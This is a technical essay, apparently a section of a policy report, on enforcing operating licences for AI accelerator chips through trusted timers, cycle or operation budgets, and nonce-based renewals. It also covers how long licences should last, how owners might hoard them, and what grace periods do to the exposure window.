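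An operating licence could use much of this. The counts of resets and restarts show that something interrupted a chip's timer, though not how long the chip was off. If an authority received these counts in a signed report before each renewal, it could ask why a supposedly busy accelerator had reset 40 times in a month.

A licensing scheme couldn't let owners clear the timer, as they can with a TPM. Someone selling a PC has a good reason to wipe its TPM, which resets the timer to zero, but the owner of a licensed accelerator could do the same whenever a licence was about to expire. The designers would have to remove the clear command or reserve it for the licensing authority.

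### What the module can establish after a power cut

When a module without a battery starts up, it can establish only that the current date is no earlier than certain recorded dates. One is the last time it saved to non-volatile memory. Another is the issue date of its newest valid licence, since the authority can't have signed that licence in the future. The sample licence in the previous section would need an extra line for the issue date. The start date can't be used instead, because an authority may issue April's licence in mid-March, and a chip that took the start date as the current date would then set its clock two weeks ahead.

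Suppose the buyer in Japan switches the server off at the start of 10 March, and its new owner in Shanghai switches it on at the start of 20 March. The chips last saved the time on 10 March, and their newest licence dates from 1 March. Their timers therefore resume from 10 March with 21 days left. The licence's expiry date is 31 March, but the chips run until 10 April. If the server had spent six months in a warehouse, it would still have had 21 days left.

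Without a battery, a 30-day licence becomes roughly 30 days of powered time. An owner who ran the chips for eight hours a day could spread it over 90 days. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar risk with cycle counters, where an operator secretly leaves a chip idle to save up its allowance. They suggest the authority could require usage reports.

Powered time is nearly as good as calendar time for limiting how much work a smuggled chip can do. The owner in Shanghai gets 21 days of computing instead of 11, but he can't get more than 30 days from any monthly licence. Powered time is much worse for an international agreement under which every chip has to stop by a certain date, because a government could put thousands of newly licensed accelerators into storage and switch them on a year later.

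The missing battery causes little trouble for lawful chips as long as they keep receiving licences. If a server is off for six weeks, its timer is six weeks behind when it restarts, but the next licence moves the timer forward to the new issue date. A timer stays behind only if its chip no longer receives licences, and those are the chips the authority most wants to stop.

The saved time needs the same protection against replacement as the record of used licences, or an owner could set the timer back by restoring an old copy. One-time fuses could provide this protection. Blowing one fuse per day would use no more fuses than counting daily licences, but blowing one per hour would use almost 44,000 over five years, so fuses suit a daily record better than an hourly one.

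### The time since the last save

A module that saves the time once an hour can lose almost an hour in a power cut. If it saves at 14:00 and the power fails at 14:59, the timer restarts at 14:00 and counts the same 59 minutes again. One accidental power cut would hardly matter, but if an owner could cut the power shortly before every save, the timer would repeat the same hour forever and the licence would never run out.

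Rounding up, which O'Gara and colleagues propose for counters in general, removes this advantage. At each start, the module adds a full hour to the saved time and stores the result before it unlocks the accelerator. If the last saved time was 14:00, the timer restarts at 15:00, whether the power failed at 14:01 or 14:59. Each restart therefore moves the timer forward by at least as much as it lost.

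Honest owners lose some licence time to this protection. If the power fails at 14:05 and returns at 14:10, the timer resumes 50 minutes ahead of the true time. One such restart a month makes no practical difference, but an engineer who restarts a faulty server 20 times in an afternoon could use up most of a day of its licence. With daily saves, the same 20 restarts would use up 20 days. If the server is off for more than an hour, the extra hour makes up for only part of the time the module failed to count.

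More frequent saves reduce the loss but wear out flash memory, which survives a limited number of writes. These figures assume that the module runs continuously for five years:

| Time between saves | Writes in five years | Most time added by one restart |
|---|---:|---:|
| One day | 1,826 | 24 hours |
| One hour | 43,830 | 1 hour |
| One minute | 2.6 million | 1 minute |
| One second | 158 million | 1 second |

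If each location in flash memory survives 100,000 writes (an assumed figure), a module could save its timer value to one location every hour for five years. To save every minute, it would have to rotate through 27 locations, which is still easy. Flash wear is a bigger problem for meters that count arithmetic operations, because their values change too quickly for the chip to save each one. Saving a timer's value every few minutes would keep both the wear and the time lost in a restart low.

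O'Gara and colleagues also describe saving the time only when the power fails. The module keeps the current count in SRAM, a fast type of memory that loses its contents without power, and a capacitor supplies enough energy to copy the count into flash memory. An honest owner then loses no time from the licence, and the flash needs few writes. But the capacitor can age or fail, and an attacker could try to disable it. As a compromise, O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving at regular intervals, such as every hour, and using the capacitor for a final save when the power fails.

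A module could combine this with rounding up by using the same idea as the TPM's "safe" flag. The final save would also write a mark to show that it had finished. If the mark was there at the next start, the timer would resume from the exact count. If not, the module would add an hour. Honest owners would lose time only when a capacitor failed, while someone who deliberately disabled the capacitor would lose up to an hour at every restart.

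### Signed time from outside

An outside server can sign the current time, and the module can check that signature just as it checks a licence. *Triad* (2023), a design for trusted time in protected programs, names two candidate services, both with defences against forged replies. NTPsec is a security-hardened version of the software computers commonly use to set their clocks over a network, and Roughtime is a protocol whose servers sign the time they send. The flexHEG memo lists a cryptographically verified timestamp among the inputs a security processor might use.

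A valid signature doesn't show how long a message took to arrive. The owner's host computer could receive a message signed on 10 March and pass it on ten days later, leaving the timer ten days behind. By itself, a signed time shows only the earliest the current date could be, as does a licence's issue date.

To get a latest possible date as well, the module has to send a request with a nonce and time the reply with its own counter. If the reply carries a signed time of 12:00:00 and arrives three seconds after the request, the correct time is between 12:00:00 and 12:00:03. A host that delays the reply widens the range, and the module can reject any reply that takes more than, say, a minute.

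This also works without a network connection, but less precisely. A technician could carry the request out of an isolated data centre on a storage device and bring back the answer two days later. The module would have the date to within two days, provided it had stayed powered and kept counting in the meantime. If its clock were set to the latest possible time, an honest owner would lose at most two days of a 30-day licence, whereas setting it to the earliest would let an owner gain time by delaying the reply.

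Whoever signs the time has power over every chip that accepts it. Suppose three regulators have to sign each operating licence, but a single company runs the time server. That company could stop all the chips by signing a date in 2090. If the chips also accepted corrections that moved the date back, it could keep expired licences working. The key that signs the time therefore needs as much protection as the keys that sign the licences, and the same parties should control both.

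Satellites can deliver the time to places without an internet connection. O'Gara and colleagues discuss using satellites to check a chip's location. They warn that GPS is vulnerable to false signals, and suggest that Satellite Time and Location (STL) and the authenticated signals of Europe's Galileo system may resist them better. Chip owners would probably have to install antennas, and whoever ran the scheme would have to pay for access to some services.

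However, the owner also controls the antenna, so he could record genuine signals in March and play them to the chip in April. O'Gara and colleagues note that defending against replayed signals may require a secure clock near the chip. Galileo's authentication also works only if the receiver already has the approximate time, because the satellites broadcast each verification key shortly after the messages it protects. Once a key is public, a forger can use it to make a false message that a receiver with no clock would accept. Satellite time can therefore correct a running clock but can't safely restart a stopped one, which makes it a poor substitute for a battery. Correction alone adds little to a licensing scheme where clocks drift by less than a minute a month.

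### Trusted time in Intel SGX

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program run in an enclave, a protected part of memory that the operating system can't read or alter. Cloud customers can use enclaves to keep their data from the company that runs the machine. These customers, like a licensing authority, need a program to behave correctly on a computer that somebody else controls.

A program with protected memory still needed a trustworthy clock. *SvTPM* (2019), a design for a software TPM, describes the clock Intel then offered to enclaves, as these protected programs are called. The clock was part of the management engine, a separate processor within Intel's hardware, and an enclave read it through another protected program. It worked offline and counted seconds from a reference point, so a program could tell how much time had passed since its last reading. That would be precise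 enough for a monthly licence, but SvTPM needed much finer timing.

The main processor has a counter that measures nanoseconds, but the first version of SGX didn't let enclaves read it directly. The second version did, but *SvTPM* warns that the operating system can manipulate the values. Developers therefore built clocks in software. *Snort Intrusion Detection System with Intel Software Guard Extension (Intel SGX)* (2018) prints the code for one, a loop that adds one to a number as fast as it can. The program divides that number by the processor's speed to get microseconds. A hostile operating system can't make the count go down, but it can slow the clock by any amount by pausing the loop. The developers called this clock a temporary workaround. SvTPM used a similar loop and regularly corrected it from the management engine's clock.

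Triad instead uses enclaves on several machines. Each enclave normally reads its own processor's counter, but it can also get the time from the other enclaves or an outside service. To detect a change in the counter's rate, Triad counts the additions the processor completes over a few milliseconds. If the result differs from the counter by more than 5 percent, the enclave shuts down. An attacker might change the processor's speed to match, so Triad also times access to main memory, whose speed software can't change.

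With a 5 percent tolerance, a licence timer could run slow enough to turn 30 days into 31.6. An authority could probably accept an extra day and a half, but the test would have to cover the whole licence period, not just a few milliseconds after an interruption.

The arrangement between machines has a more serious weakness. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025), in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, found that an attacker who controls one machine's operating system can change the speed of that machine's enclave clock. If that clock runs fast, uncompromised machines can copy its time, so that their own clocks jump arbitrarily far ahead, and then pass the error on to others. In a data centre full of licensed accelerators, one faulty or sabotaged chip could make thousands of valid licences appear expired.

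*TriHaRd* (2025) presents a protocol meant to resist such attacks better. Its experiments used three nodes, one of them malicious. The malicious node made its own counter jump forward and delayed messages to the time service and the other enclaves. This setup suits a network in which most machines are honest, but not a smuggled server, where one person controls every chip and can interfere with all the clocks. Comparing accelerators' clocks could help a lawful operator find a faulty timer, but it gives the authority little protection against the operator.

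*SoK* (2025), a survey of the trustworthiness of digital clocks, describes three other building blocks. Arm's TrustZone gives protected software direct access to a secure counter and timer. For SGX, T3E takes its time from a TPM, and Timeseal protects Intel's timing service against delays. The survey finds that none of these includes a secure way to synchronise with outside time, and that any program that needs trusted time must run inside the protected environment, where its bugs add to the security risk.

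The SGX experience suggests that an accelerator should keep time on a small separate processor with its own oscillator, which the host's operating system can't pause. Intel's management engine was closer to this design than any of the later software clocks. A licence check also needs to do much less than a general enclave. It only has to compare two dates about once a minute, so the code that needs trusted time can be very short.

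### Interference with the timer

The possible failures differ greatly in how much an owner gains from them:

| Interference | Effect on the licence | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the power to a timer without a battery | Time spent switched off doesn't count | A battery, or a fresh date from the authority before each start |
| Restoring an old copy of the saved time | The timer repeats days that it has already counted | Fuses, and the ID of the newest licence |
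| Slowing the oscillator | The licence lasts longer in proportion | A second oscillator, and sensors for temperature and voltage |
| Stopping the oscillator | The licence never expires | A lock that closes when the ticks stop |
| Delaying signed time | The timer lags by the length of the delay | A nonce and a time limit on the reply |
| Pushing the timer forward | Lawful chips stop early | A signed correction from the authority |

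The authority can detect a slow timer simply by having the module compare it with a fresh signed time at each renewal. After 30 days, natural drift accounts for about 52 seconds of difference, so a gap of an hour suggests a fault or interference. This check would catch a dishonest buyer who planned to keep renewing, but it wouldn't stop one who expected no further licence and only wanted to extend the last one.

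The defence against such an owner has to work locally, and it has to deal with a stopped oscillator first. Slowing the timer to half speed makes a 30-day licence last 60 days, but stopping it gives the owner unlimited use. The previous section described computing circuits that stop unless the security module re-enables them every minute. If the timer's ticks generate the re-enabling signal, stopping the oscillator also stops those circuits.

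The same signal could make slowing the timer less worthwhile. Each tick could allow the accelerator only as many main-clock cycles as it runs in one minute at full speed, plus a small margin. If the owner slowed the timer to half speed, the accelerator would use up its cycles in the first half of each interval and wait for the next tick. A 30-day licence would last 60 days, but the accelerator would do hardly any more work in total.

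## Usage meters and one-time challenges in place of a clock

An operating licence can limit how much work a chip does rather than when it may run, so the chip needs no trusted timer. If the licence permits a fixed number of the chip's own clock cycles, an owner who slows the clock makes the licence last longer but gets no more computing from it, because the chip slows down too. Neither of Petrie's two designs uses calendar time. The 2024 design counts clock cycles, while the 2025 design counts operations and requires the chip to include a random number it has never used before in each request for a new licence.

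### A budget of clock cycles

The sample licence in Petrie's 2024 paper permits 10^15 clock cycles on one chip. The paper gives no clock speed, but 1.7 billion cycles per second (1.7 GHz) is plausible for a data-centre accelerator. At that speed, the chip would use up the licence in about 6.8 days. At 1.2 GHz, the same licence would last 9.6 days. Thirty days of continuous running at 1.7 GHz would need a licence for about 4.4 × 10^15 cycles.

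Petrie chose cycles partly because they are the closest measure of how long somebody has used a chip, which makes them easy to write regulations around. Every AI chip can count them, and most probably have several clocks whose counts the firmware can compare. He also wanted only to enable or disable chips, so he didn't need to know what kind of work they were doing. He therefore expects the change to be simpler than the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021.

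He doesn't list the lack of a trusted clock among his reasons, but it would probably have ruled out calendar dates anyway. He wanted a design that could work on chips already sold, and a firmware update can't add the battery a clock needs to keep time while the chip is off.

A cycle budget is a crude limit, though, because it runs down even while the chip waits for data and treats a dangerous training run the same as a weather forecast. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), which argues for slowing AI work by degrees, criticises existing governance proposals for offering only on-or-off control. That objection matters little for smuggled chips, which the authority wants to disable entirely, but it matters more for an agreement meant to stop large training runs and leave other computing alone.

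### Counting the work itself

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would set the budget in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, the additions and multiplications that make up most AI computing. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 of them per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or nearly 600,000 per cycle at 1.7 GHz. A licence for 10^15 cycles therefore covers between zero and about 5.9 × 10^20 operations, depending on how busy the chip is. A FLOP budget would run down only when the chip did arithmetic.

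Laws already define large training runs by the number of operations. The EU's AI Act, as Ansari notes, places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. But operators spread a run over many chips. If 20,000 chips shared a run of that size equally, each would perform 5 × 10^20 operations, which is less than an H100 can do in a week at full speed. A meter on one chip couldn't distinguish the chip's share of the run from a week of unrelated small jobs. To limit the size of training runs, the authority would have to limit the total allowance it gave each owner.

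How well a usage limit works also depends on what the meter counts. O'Gara and colleagues adapt a list from RAND that matches each measurable quantity with the work it reflects. Floating-point counts reflect high-accuracy matrix multiplication, and integer counts reflect the high-speed kind. Traffic between chips reflects training or running a model across several of them, and traffic to the host computer includes checkpoints and training data. Energy and clock cycles show only that the hardware is in use. If a licence limited only floating-point operations, an owner could avoid the limit by converting some of the work to integers. Metering several quantities would make this harder, and O'Gara and colleagues add that it would help expose tampering with any one meter.

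Another option is to meter only the tensor cores, the circuits that AI chips use for matrix multiplication. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which matrix multiplication accounts for over 90 percent of the floating-point operations in large language models. A tensor-core meter would capture most of that work and leave many other programs unrestricted. An owner could avoid the meter by moving the multiplications to the chip's general-purpose circuits, but they would run much more slowly there.

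AI chips already count many of these things to help programmers find faults and improve speed. However, O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset these performance counters, and Monfared and colleagues warn that somebody with full control of the host computer can also forge or suppress the readings. A licence meter would have to prevent such tampering and reset only on permitted occasions, such as a renewal. Ansari considers adapted performance counters the cheapest kind of meter and the weakest against a determined owner, and suggests them for domestic regulation of cooperative companies. For international agreements, Ansari suggests a meter in a sealed security processor.

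Monfared and colleagues try to do without a trusted meter. A remote computer sends the chip a series of calculations and times the answers, which take longer if the chip is busy with something else. Each calculation contains new random data, so the owner can't prepare answers in advance. The method works even if the owner has modified the chip's firmware, but it gives statistical evidence of activity instead of an exact count, and the calculations use power and computing time. It also can't stop a chip, so an authority might use it to check an owner's claim that a chip had been idle, but not to enforce a licence.

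Whatever unit a licence uses, an official could accidentally sign one for far too much. Chandra and colleagues propose a fixed maximum in the accelerator hardware that no licence can exceed, which would catch this mistake. It would offer less protection against a thief with the authority's private key, who could sign many licences just below the maximum unless the limit also applied to their total.

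### Why a restart wastes the allowance

In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip loses the rest of its current allowance when the power goes off. If restarts come at random moments, each one wastes half a licence on average, or 3.4 days of running for the sample licence at 1.7 GHz. The chip could save the remaining allowance in ordinary flash memory, but an owner could refill the meter by restoring an old copy. To prevent this, the chip would need memory that only it could rewrite.

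Solving this with one-time fuses would take many fuses. A chip running continuously on the sample licence would use about 268 licences in five years, with one fuse to record each. If the chip also blew a fuse after every tenth of a licence, a restart would waste at most a tenth of a licence, but the total would rise to about 2,680 fuses. Making each licence a tenth of the size would have the same effect and need as many fuses. Existing chips might have enough spare fuses to record 268 licences, but not enough for either of these improvements.

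Wasted licences do an honest owner little harm if the authority replaces them promptly. But a dishonest owner can save ten licences for later and blame power cuts for their loss. The authority could tell the two owners apart using the signed usage reports that Petrie suggests.

### A fresh request at every start

Petrie's 2024 paper also outlines an alternative for chips that have no secure place to record used licences. The chip generates a nonce, and the authority signs a reply that works only for that nonce. With the necessary checks filled in, the exchange could run as follows:

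1. At power-on, the chip generates a long random number, holds it in working memory and refuses to compute.
2. The owner sends the number to the authority, along with the chip's ID.
3. If the authority has approved that chip, it signs a reply containing the number, the ID and an allowance.
4. The chip checks the signature, the ID and the number. If all three are correct, it deletes the number, adds the allowance to its meter and starts work.
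5. When the allowance runs low, the chip generates a new number and the owner applies again.

The chip accepts a reply only if it matches the number in its current request, so an old reply fails. Losing that number in a power failure is safe, because the chip generates a new one at the next start and rejects any reply to the earlier request. The chip doesn't need to know the date either, because nobody could have signed a reply to a number before the chip generated it. It has to permanently store only its ID and the authority's public key, neither of which changes.

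However, a nonce doesn't limit how long the chip may run after it starts, so Petrie's version uses a meter that permits only a set number of operations before the next request. The meter can use ordinary working memory because a power cut resets it to zero, which stops the chip instead of giving the owner a new allowance.

The buyer in Japan switches the smuggled server off on 10 March, and its new owner in Shanghai switches it on again on 20 March. With dated licences and battery-powered clocks, the chips would work for another 11 days. With unused cycle licences in storage, they would work until those ran out. With nonces, they wouldn't start until the authority answered a new request. The buyer could forward the requests to pretend the chips were still in Japan, but once the authority refused him, the chips would stop when their current allowance ran out or the power failed. To bring any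 allowance to Shanghai, the smuggler would have to keep the chips powered for the whole journey.

This protection makes lawful owners depend on the authority for every start. A data centre can store dated licences or cycle licences in advance and use them to restart its chips while the network is down, but it can't store replies to nonces that don't exist yet. If a storm cut off both the power and the network, the chips would stay idle until somebody carried their requests out and brought the replies back. Another power cut before the replies arrived would make them useless.

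The authority also has to sign replies day and night. It could sign a month's dated licences in one session on an isolated machine, but to answer requests within minutes it must keep the private key on a system that outsiders can send messages to.

### Thousands of checks on one chip

Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, across the chip and repeats this exchange in each one. Each block generates its own nonce, checks its own licence and keeps its own allowance, which starts at zero at power-on and falls by one with every operation the block performs.

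A block can control a very simple function. Petrie gives the example of a switch that sends data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. If even a few such switches stopped working, data would go to the wrong places and the chip's results would be useless. An attacker would therefore have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control.

Since each block counts its own operations, the chip has thousands of separate allowances, and the busiest block runs out first. Petrie bases several of his estimates on daily licences, but because the blocks don't measure days, a daily licence would have to contain enough operations for the busiest block to work for a day. At 1.7 GHz and one operation per cycle, that is about 1.5 × 10^14 operations, which fits in a 48-bit counter. A chip that did little work could make the same allowance last for weeks, provided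 its power stayed on.

Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them in the signature-checking circuit. The random number generator needs about 70 and uses a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates that keeps switching with slightly irregular timing. Ten thousand blocks would need up to 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of an H100's total. Petrie acknowledges that fitting so many blocks among the other circuits could complicate the chip's physical design.

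The nonces are 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 different values. To estimate how often a new nonce would match one that the authority had already approved, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day for five years. He gives the total as 36 × 10^12 licences, but those factors multiply to 3.65 × 10^12. His total would be about right for 10,000 blocks per chip. The chance of a match is then about one in 10^26 instead of his one in 10^25, so his conclusion that it is negligible still holds. An attacker who could try a billion nonces a second for a year would have roughly a one in three billion chance of finding a match, which would unlock only one block.

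A faulty random number generator is a more realistic danger. If an attacker could make the generator repeat an earlier output, perhaps by changing the chip's voltage, an old licence would work again. Petrie suggests combining the output of several random sources, so that the result is unpredictable as long as at least one source is.

The licence he describes also doesn't include the chip's ID. Nonces are random and don't identify the chip that generated them, so an owner with one approved chip could submit nonces from an unapproved chip instead. The authority would control how many chips ran, but not which ones. Each block could prevent this by storing the chip's ID and rejecting any licence that named a different one.

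Sending a separate nonce from every block creates more traffic than sending a single licence per chip. Petrie puts the output at about 10 kilobytes, enough for some 600 nonces of 128 bits. A thousand blocks would send 16 kilobytes, and 10,000 would send 160 kilobytes. These are small files, but Petrie expects them to raise concerns about data theft, especially in data centres with no outside connection. Random numbers look like encrypted data, so an operator couldn't easily confirm that the chip was sending only nonces.

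Under Petrie's assumptions, the authority would also have to sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. With one dated licence per chip per month, it would need to sign only one every 2.6 seconds for a million chips.

Having many blocks also makes accidental failures more likely. If one block in a million were faulty, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one bad block. Petrie thinks manufacturers can manage this risk with the methods they already use for other repeated circuits.

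### Blocks without random numbers or cryptography

Petrie recommends putting several types of block on the same chip, so that an attacker who finds a weakness in one type can't unlock the whole chip. His main design depends on random numbers and public-key cryptography, and he outlines three others that avoid one or both.

Instead of using random numbers, a block can combine its own ID with a count of the licences it has used. This gives a unique nonce each time, but the block must blow a fuse for each licence. Petrie's 2,000 fuses would cover daily licences for five years and leave 174 for extra restarts, or about 35 a year. Ten thousand such blocks would need 20 million fuses. Blowing a fuse requires a high voltage from outside the block, and an attacker who cut it off might be able to stop the count and reuse a licence.

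Petrie doesn't discuss this, but with this type of nonce the authority could work out a block's next ID and count for itself, then sign licences before the chip asked for them. The chip could then restart without contacting anyone, but its owner could also save licences for later.

Another type replaces public-key cryptography, which future quantum computers might break. The block and the authority share a secret 256-bit key, and the block uses a standard cipher, AES-256, to check that a reply came from somebody who has it. Unlike a public key, this key must stay secret, because anyone who has it could forge replies. Petrie would give each block its own key, so that extracting one wouldn't unlock the others. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, the authority would have to protect ten billion keys, or 320 gigabytes of data.

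Petrie claims that tens of thousands of these blocks would take up less than 1 percent of a modern chip. He bases this on an AES circuit with an area of 20 square micrometres on an older manufacturing process. That figure is almost certainly a misprint, because that area fits only a few dozen logic gates and an AES circuit needs thousands.

The simplest type uses no cryptography. The block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, each nonce selects 50 of them, and a valid licence must contain those 50 bits. Every licence reveals part of the secret, so Petrie uses monthly licences and allows for about 100 over five years, including those needed after restarts. Together they would reveal at most 5,000 bits. An attacker who had recorded them all would know about 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the rest, which Petrie estimates would take 2^25 attempts. If a built-in delay limited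 the attacker to one attempt per second, guessing would take about a year.

The true time could be much shorter or somewhat longer. If every attempt uses a new nonce, some nonces will select mostly bits the attacker already knows. With half the secret revealed, the attacker has a three in four chance of getting each bit right, and gets all 50 right about once in 1.8 million attempts, or every three weeks. But randomly selected bits overlap, so 100 licences would usually reveal about 39 percent of the secret rather than half. A successful guess would then take about two years on average. A few extra restarts each year would therefore weaken this type of block considerably.

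### How the approaches compare

A licence can combine several of these limits. Chandra and colleagues include both a budget and an expiry date, and a nonce must be paired with a budget to stop a chip that never restarts. For preventing smuggling, a nonce with a budget looks better than a date if the chips can reliably reach the authority. For an agreement that requires every chip to stop by a certain day, only a calendar date is enough, because a chip left powered but idle can keep its operations budget indefinitely.

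| | Calendar expiry | Usage budget | Nonce with an allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The date until which the chip may run | The cycles or operations per licence | Each start, and the work done before the next request |
| What the chip must store without power | The highest licence ID and a protected record of the time, or a battery to keep the clock running | The highest licence ID used, and the remaining allowance if it is to survive a restart | Nothing that changes, if the nonce is random |
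| How it treats idle time | Counts all of it if the clock has a battery, otherwise only powered time | A cycle budget runs down while the clock is running; an operations budget doesn't | An operations allowance lasts while the chip is idle but powered, and disappears at power-off |
| Whether it works offline | Yes, until the stored licences expire | Yes, until the stored licences run out | Only until the allowance runs out or the chip restarts; then it needs a new reply, by network or by hand |

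## How long a licence should last and how renewals reach the chip

Whatever a licence limits, the authority has to decide how much to grant at a time. A short licence stops a diverted chip sooner, but a long one gives a lawful user more time to repair the network or find a missing file before the chip stops. O'Gara and colleagues treat the size of the allowance as an open research question and note that smaller allowances mean more frequent renewals. No deployed system exists to learn from, so any failure rate or repair time is an assumption.

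### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time a chip can keep running after the authority stops renewing its licence. Suppose each licence lasts L days and the chip also holds r unused licences that follow on from the current one. When renewals stop, the chip has between zero and L days left on its current licence, plus rL days from the unused ones, so the window is at most (1 + r)L days. If renewals stop at a random moment, the current licence has an average of L/2 days left, so the average window is (1/2 + r)L days.

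| Licence length | No spare licences | One spare | Three spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 days on average, at most 1 | 1.5 on average, at most 2 | 3.5 on average, at most 4 |
| 30 days | 15 on average, at most 30 | 45 on average, at most 60 | 105 on average, at most 120 |
| 90 days | 45 on average, at most 90 | 135 on average, at most 180 | 315 on average, at most 360 |

The server that the buyer in Japan sold on 10 March had 21 days left on its licences. If he had already received the next set, it would have run for 51 days, until 30 April.

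The average is a fair guide for theft, because a thief usually can't time the theft to suit the licence. But a smuggler can ship the server just after new licences are delivered and get close to the maximum, so designers of a scheme against smuggling should plan for (1 + r)L.

The window also opens only when the authority stops renewing, which may be long after the chip has gone. If inspectors visit once a year and a server disappears at a random point between visits, about six months pass on average before anyone notices, and the buyer can keep forwarding new licences until then. With 30-day licences and no spares, the server would run for about 198 days after the sale. Daily licences would reduce this only to about 183 days, so more frequent inspections would help far more than shorter licences.

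A smuggled chip loses most of its value even if it keeps working for several weeks. The $540,000 price of a server in the Taiwanese case, spread evenly over a five-year life, comes to about $296 a day. If the authority stops renewing at once, 30-day licences with one spare give the new owner 45 days of use on average, worth about $13,300, or 2.5 percent of the price. Daily licences without spares would give him half a day. He would lose heavily in both cases, so there is little reason to make licences shorter than a month just to discourage smugglers. With 90-day licences and three spares he would get 315 days, or 17 percent of the server's life, and a buyer with urgent work might accept that.

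The length of the window matters much more for an order to halt dangerous AI development. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its peak speed of 10^15 operations per second per chip needs 29 days to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. With 30-day licences and one spare, the average window is 45 days, so a developer could start such a run after the authority had stopped issuing licences and still finish it.

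The authority can't solve this by shortening the licences once an emergency begins. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes making the interval between required firmware updates programmable, so that the authorities can shorten or lengthen it as circumstances change. But a shorter interval affects only chips that have received the change. An owner who wants to keep his chips running has good reason not to install it and to use up the licences he already has. The speed of an emergency stop therefore depends on the licences issued before the emergency.

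Long licences also delay security fixes. In one version of the design by Petrie and colleagues, each licence states the lowest firmware version the chip may run, and the security processor blocks a chip with older firmware. If licences last three months, an owner can ignore an update for three months. Spare licences signed before the update still state the old version, so they extend the delay, up to the same maximum of (1 + r)L.

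### Hoarding licences

The formula assumes that the authority knows r, the number of unused licences. The authority knows r for calendar licences because it chose their dates and they expire whether or not anyone uses them.

Licences that permit a fixed amount of work don't expire, so an owner can stockpile them. Suppose the authority issues every chip one licence a week, each good for 10^15 clock cycles, or 6.8 days at 1.7 GHz. An owner who leaves a rack switched off for a year but keeps requesting licences for it collects 52 per chip. If the authority then refuses all further requests, the rack can still run for 354 days. If the weekly licences expired on a set date instead, the old ones would be useless and the owner would have at most a few days of permission left.

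*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes signed usage reports, which the authority could use to cap the number of unused licences for each chip. Suppose the cap is two and the authority has issued licences up to number 42. If the chip reports 40 as the highest number used, the owner has two left and must wait for another. Once a report shows that 41 has been used, the authority issues number 43.

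An old report doesn't help the owner, since it shows fewer licences used than a new one. He could make the number rise faster by restarting the chip, but in Petrie's design each restart discards the rest of the current licence, so he would only use up his own licences sooner.

The reports limit how much running time the owner can save up, but not when he uses it. Two spare licences and a full current one allow about 20 days of running, and he can keep the two spares for years before using them. The reports also have to leave the site, which some data centres will resist.

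### Time to repair a failed renewal

If the owner renews a 30-day licence on day 20, there are ten days to repair a fault, but the exposure window is longer. Just after the renewal, the chip has 40 days left, ten on the old licence and 30 on the new one, and this falls to ten days just before the next renewal. The average is 25 days, compared with 15 if the new licence arrived at the last moment. The formula gives the same result with r = 1/3, because ten days is a third of a licence.

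The same ten days of safety can come from shorter licences with more spares:

| Schedule | Least time left for repairs | Average exposure | Maximum exposure | Licences per chip per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30-day licences, renewed on day 20 | 10 days | 25 days | 40 days | 12 |
| 5-day licences, two spares | 10 days | 12.5 days | 15 days | 73 |
| 1-day licences, ten spares | 10 days | 10.5 days | 11 days | 365 |

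Compared with 30-day licences, five-day licences halve the average window but require six times as many renewals. Going from five days to one requires another fivefold increase in renewals and shortens the average window by only two more days. If the authority can handle weekly renewals, it gains little from daily licences.

Under all of these schedules, a chip can run for at least ten days after the authority refuses to renew its licence, and no licence length could bring that below ten days. The chip receives no new licence whether the authority has refused it or the network has failed, so if it can survive ten days of network failure, it can also run for ten days after a refusal. The only way to shorten this period further is to repair faults faster, so that lawful owners need less time in reserve.

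Some commercial software already keeps a reserve of this kind. Inductive Automation's *Leased Licensing* describes a lease for the company's industrial control software. The software contacts a licence server every hour, and each successful contact resets a four-hour timeout. If the server is unreachable, the software keeps running until the timeout ends, which gives the customer at least three hours to fix the problem. In the formula's terms, this is a one-hour licence with three spares. With the same proportions, a 40-day timeout would mean a renewal every ten days.

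The reserve a data centre needs depends on the kind of failure. Suppose each renewal fails independently with a probability of 1 in 10,000. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, the chance that at least one renewal fails in a given round is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63 percent. With one-day licences and no spares, at least one chip would lack a licence on about 19 days out of 30.

If the operator notices the missing licence and tries again the next day, the chance that any chip fails twice falls to about 1 in 10,000 per round. After a few attempts, independent failures hardly matter.

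Retrying doesn't help when a failure affects every chip together. The authority's server might go down, a software update might corrupt the list of device IDs, or a clerk might suspend an owner's account by mistake. The reserve has to last longer than the slowest likely repair. A technical fault may take hours to fix, but an owner who needs an official to reverse a decision could wait through a holiday weekend or longer. Ten days would cover most such cases, though a dispute over whether the owner is still eligible could easily take longer.

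A calendar licence for a spare chip expires even while the chip sits on the shelf. The operator has to keep renewing it so that the chip works as soon as it replaces a broken one, or wait for a new licence during the repair. For the authority, licensed spares are also a diversion risk, because nobody in the data centre would miss their computing power.

### Grace periods

A grace period lets a chip continue for some days after its licence expires. If the chip still runs at full speed, the grace period effectively lengthens the licence, and the exposure window grows by the same number of days. Operators may also come to treat the end of the grace period as the real deadline. Early renewal with warnings gives an honest owner the same protection while keeping the length of the exposure window explicit.

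Reducing a chip's speed during the grace period would limit the extra work a diverted chip could do. Ten days at a tenth of normal speed would allow only one extra day's worth of work, while a lawful operator could save results and keep a small service running. The reduced speed wouldn't be enough for a large training run, because the other chips would have to wait for the slow one. The operator would have to replace that chip or pause the run.

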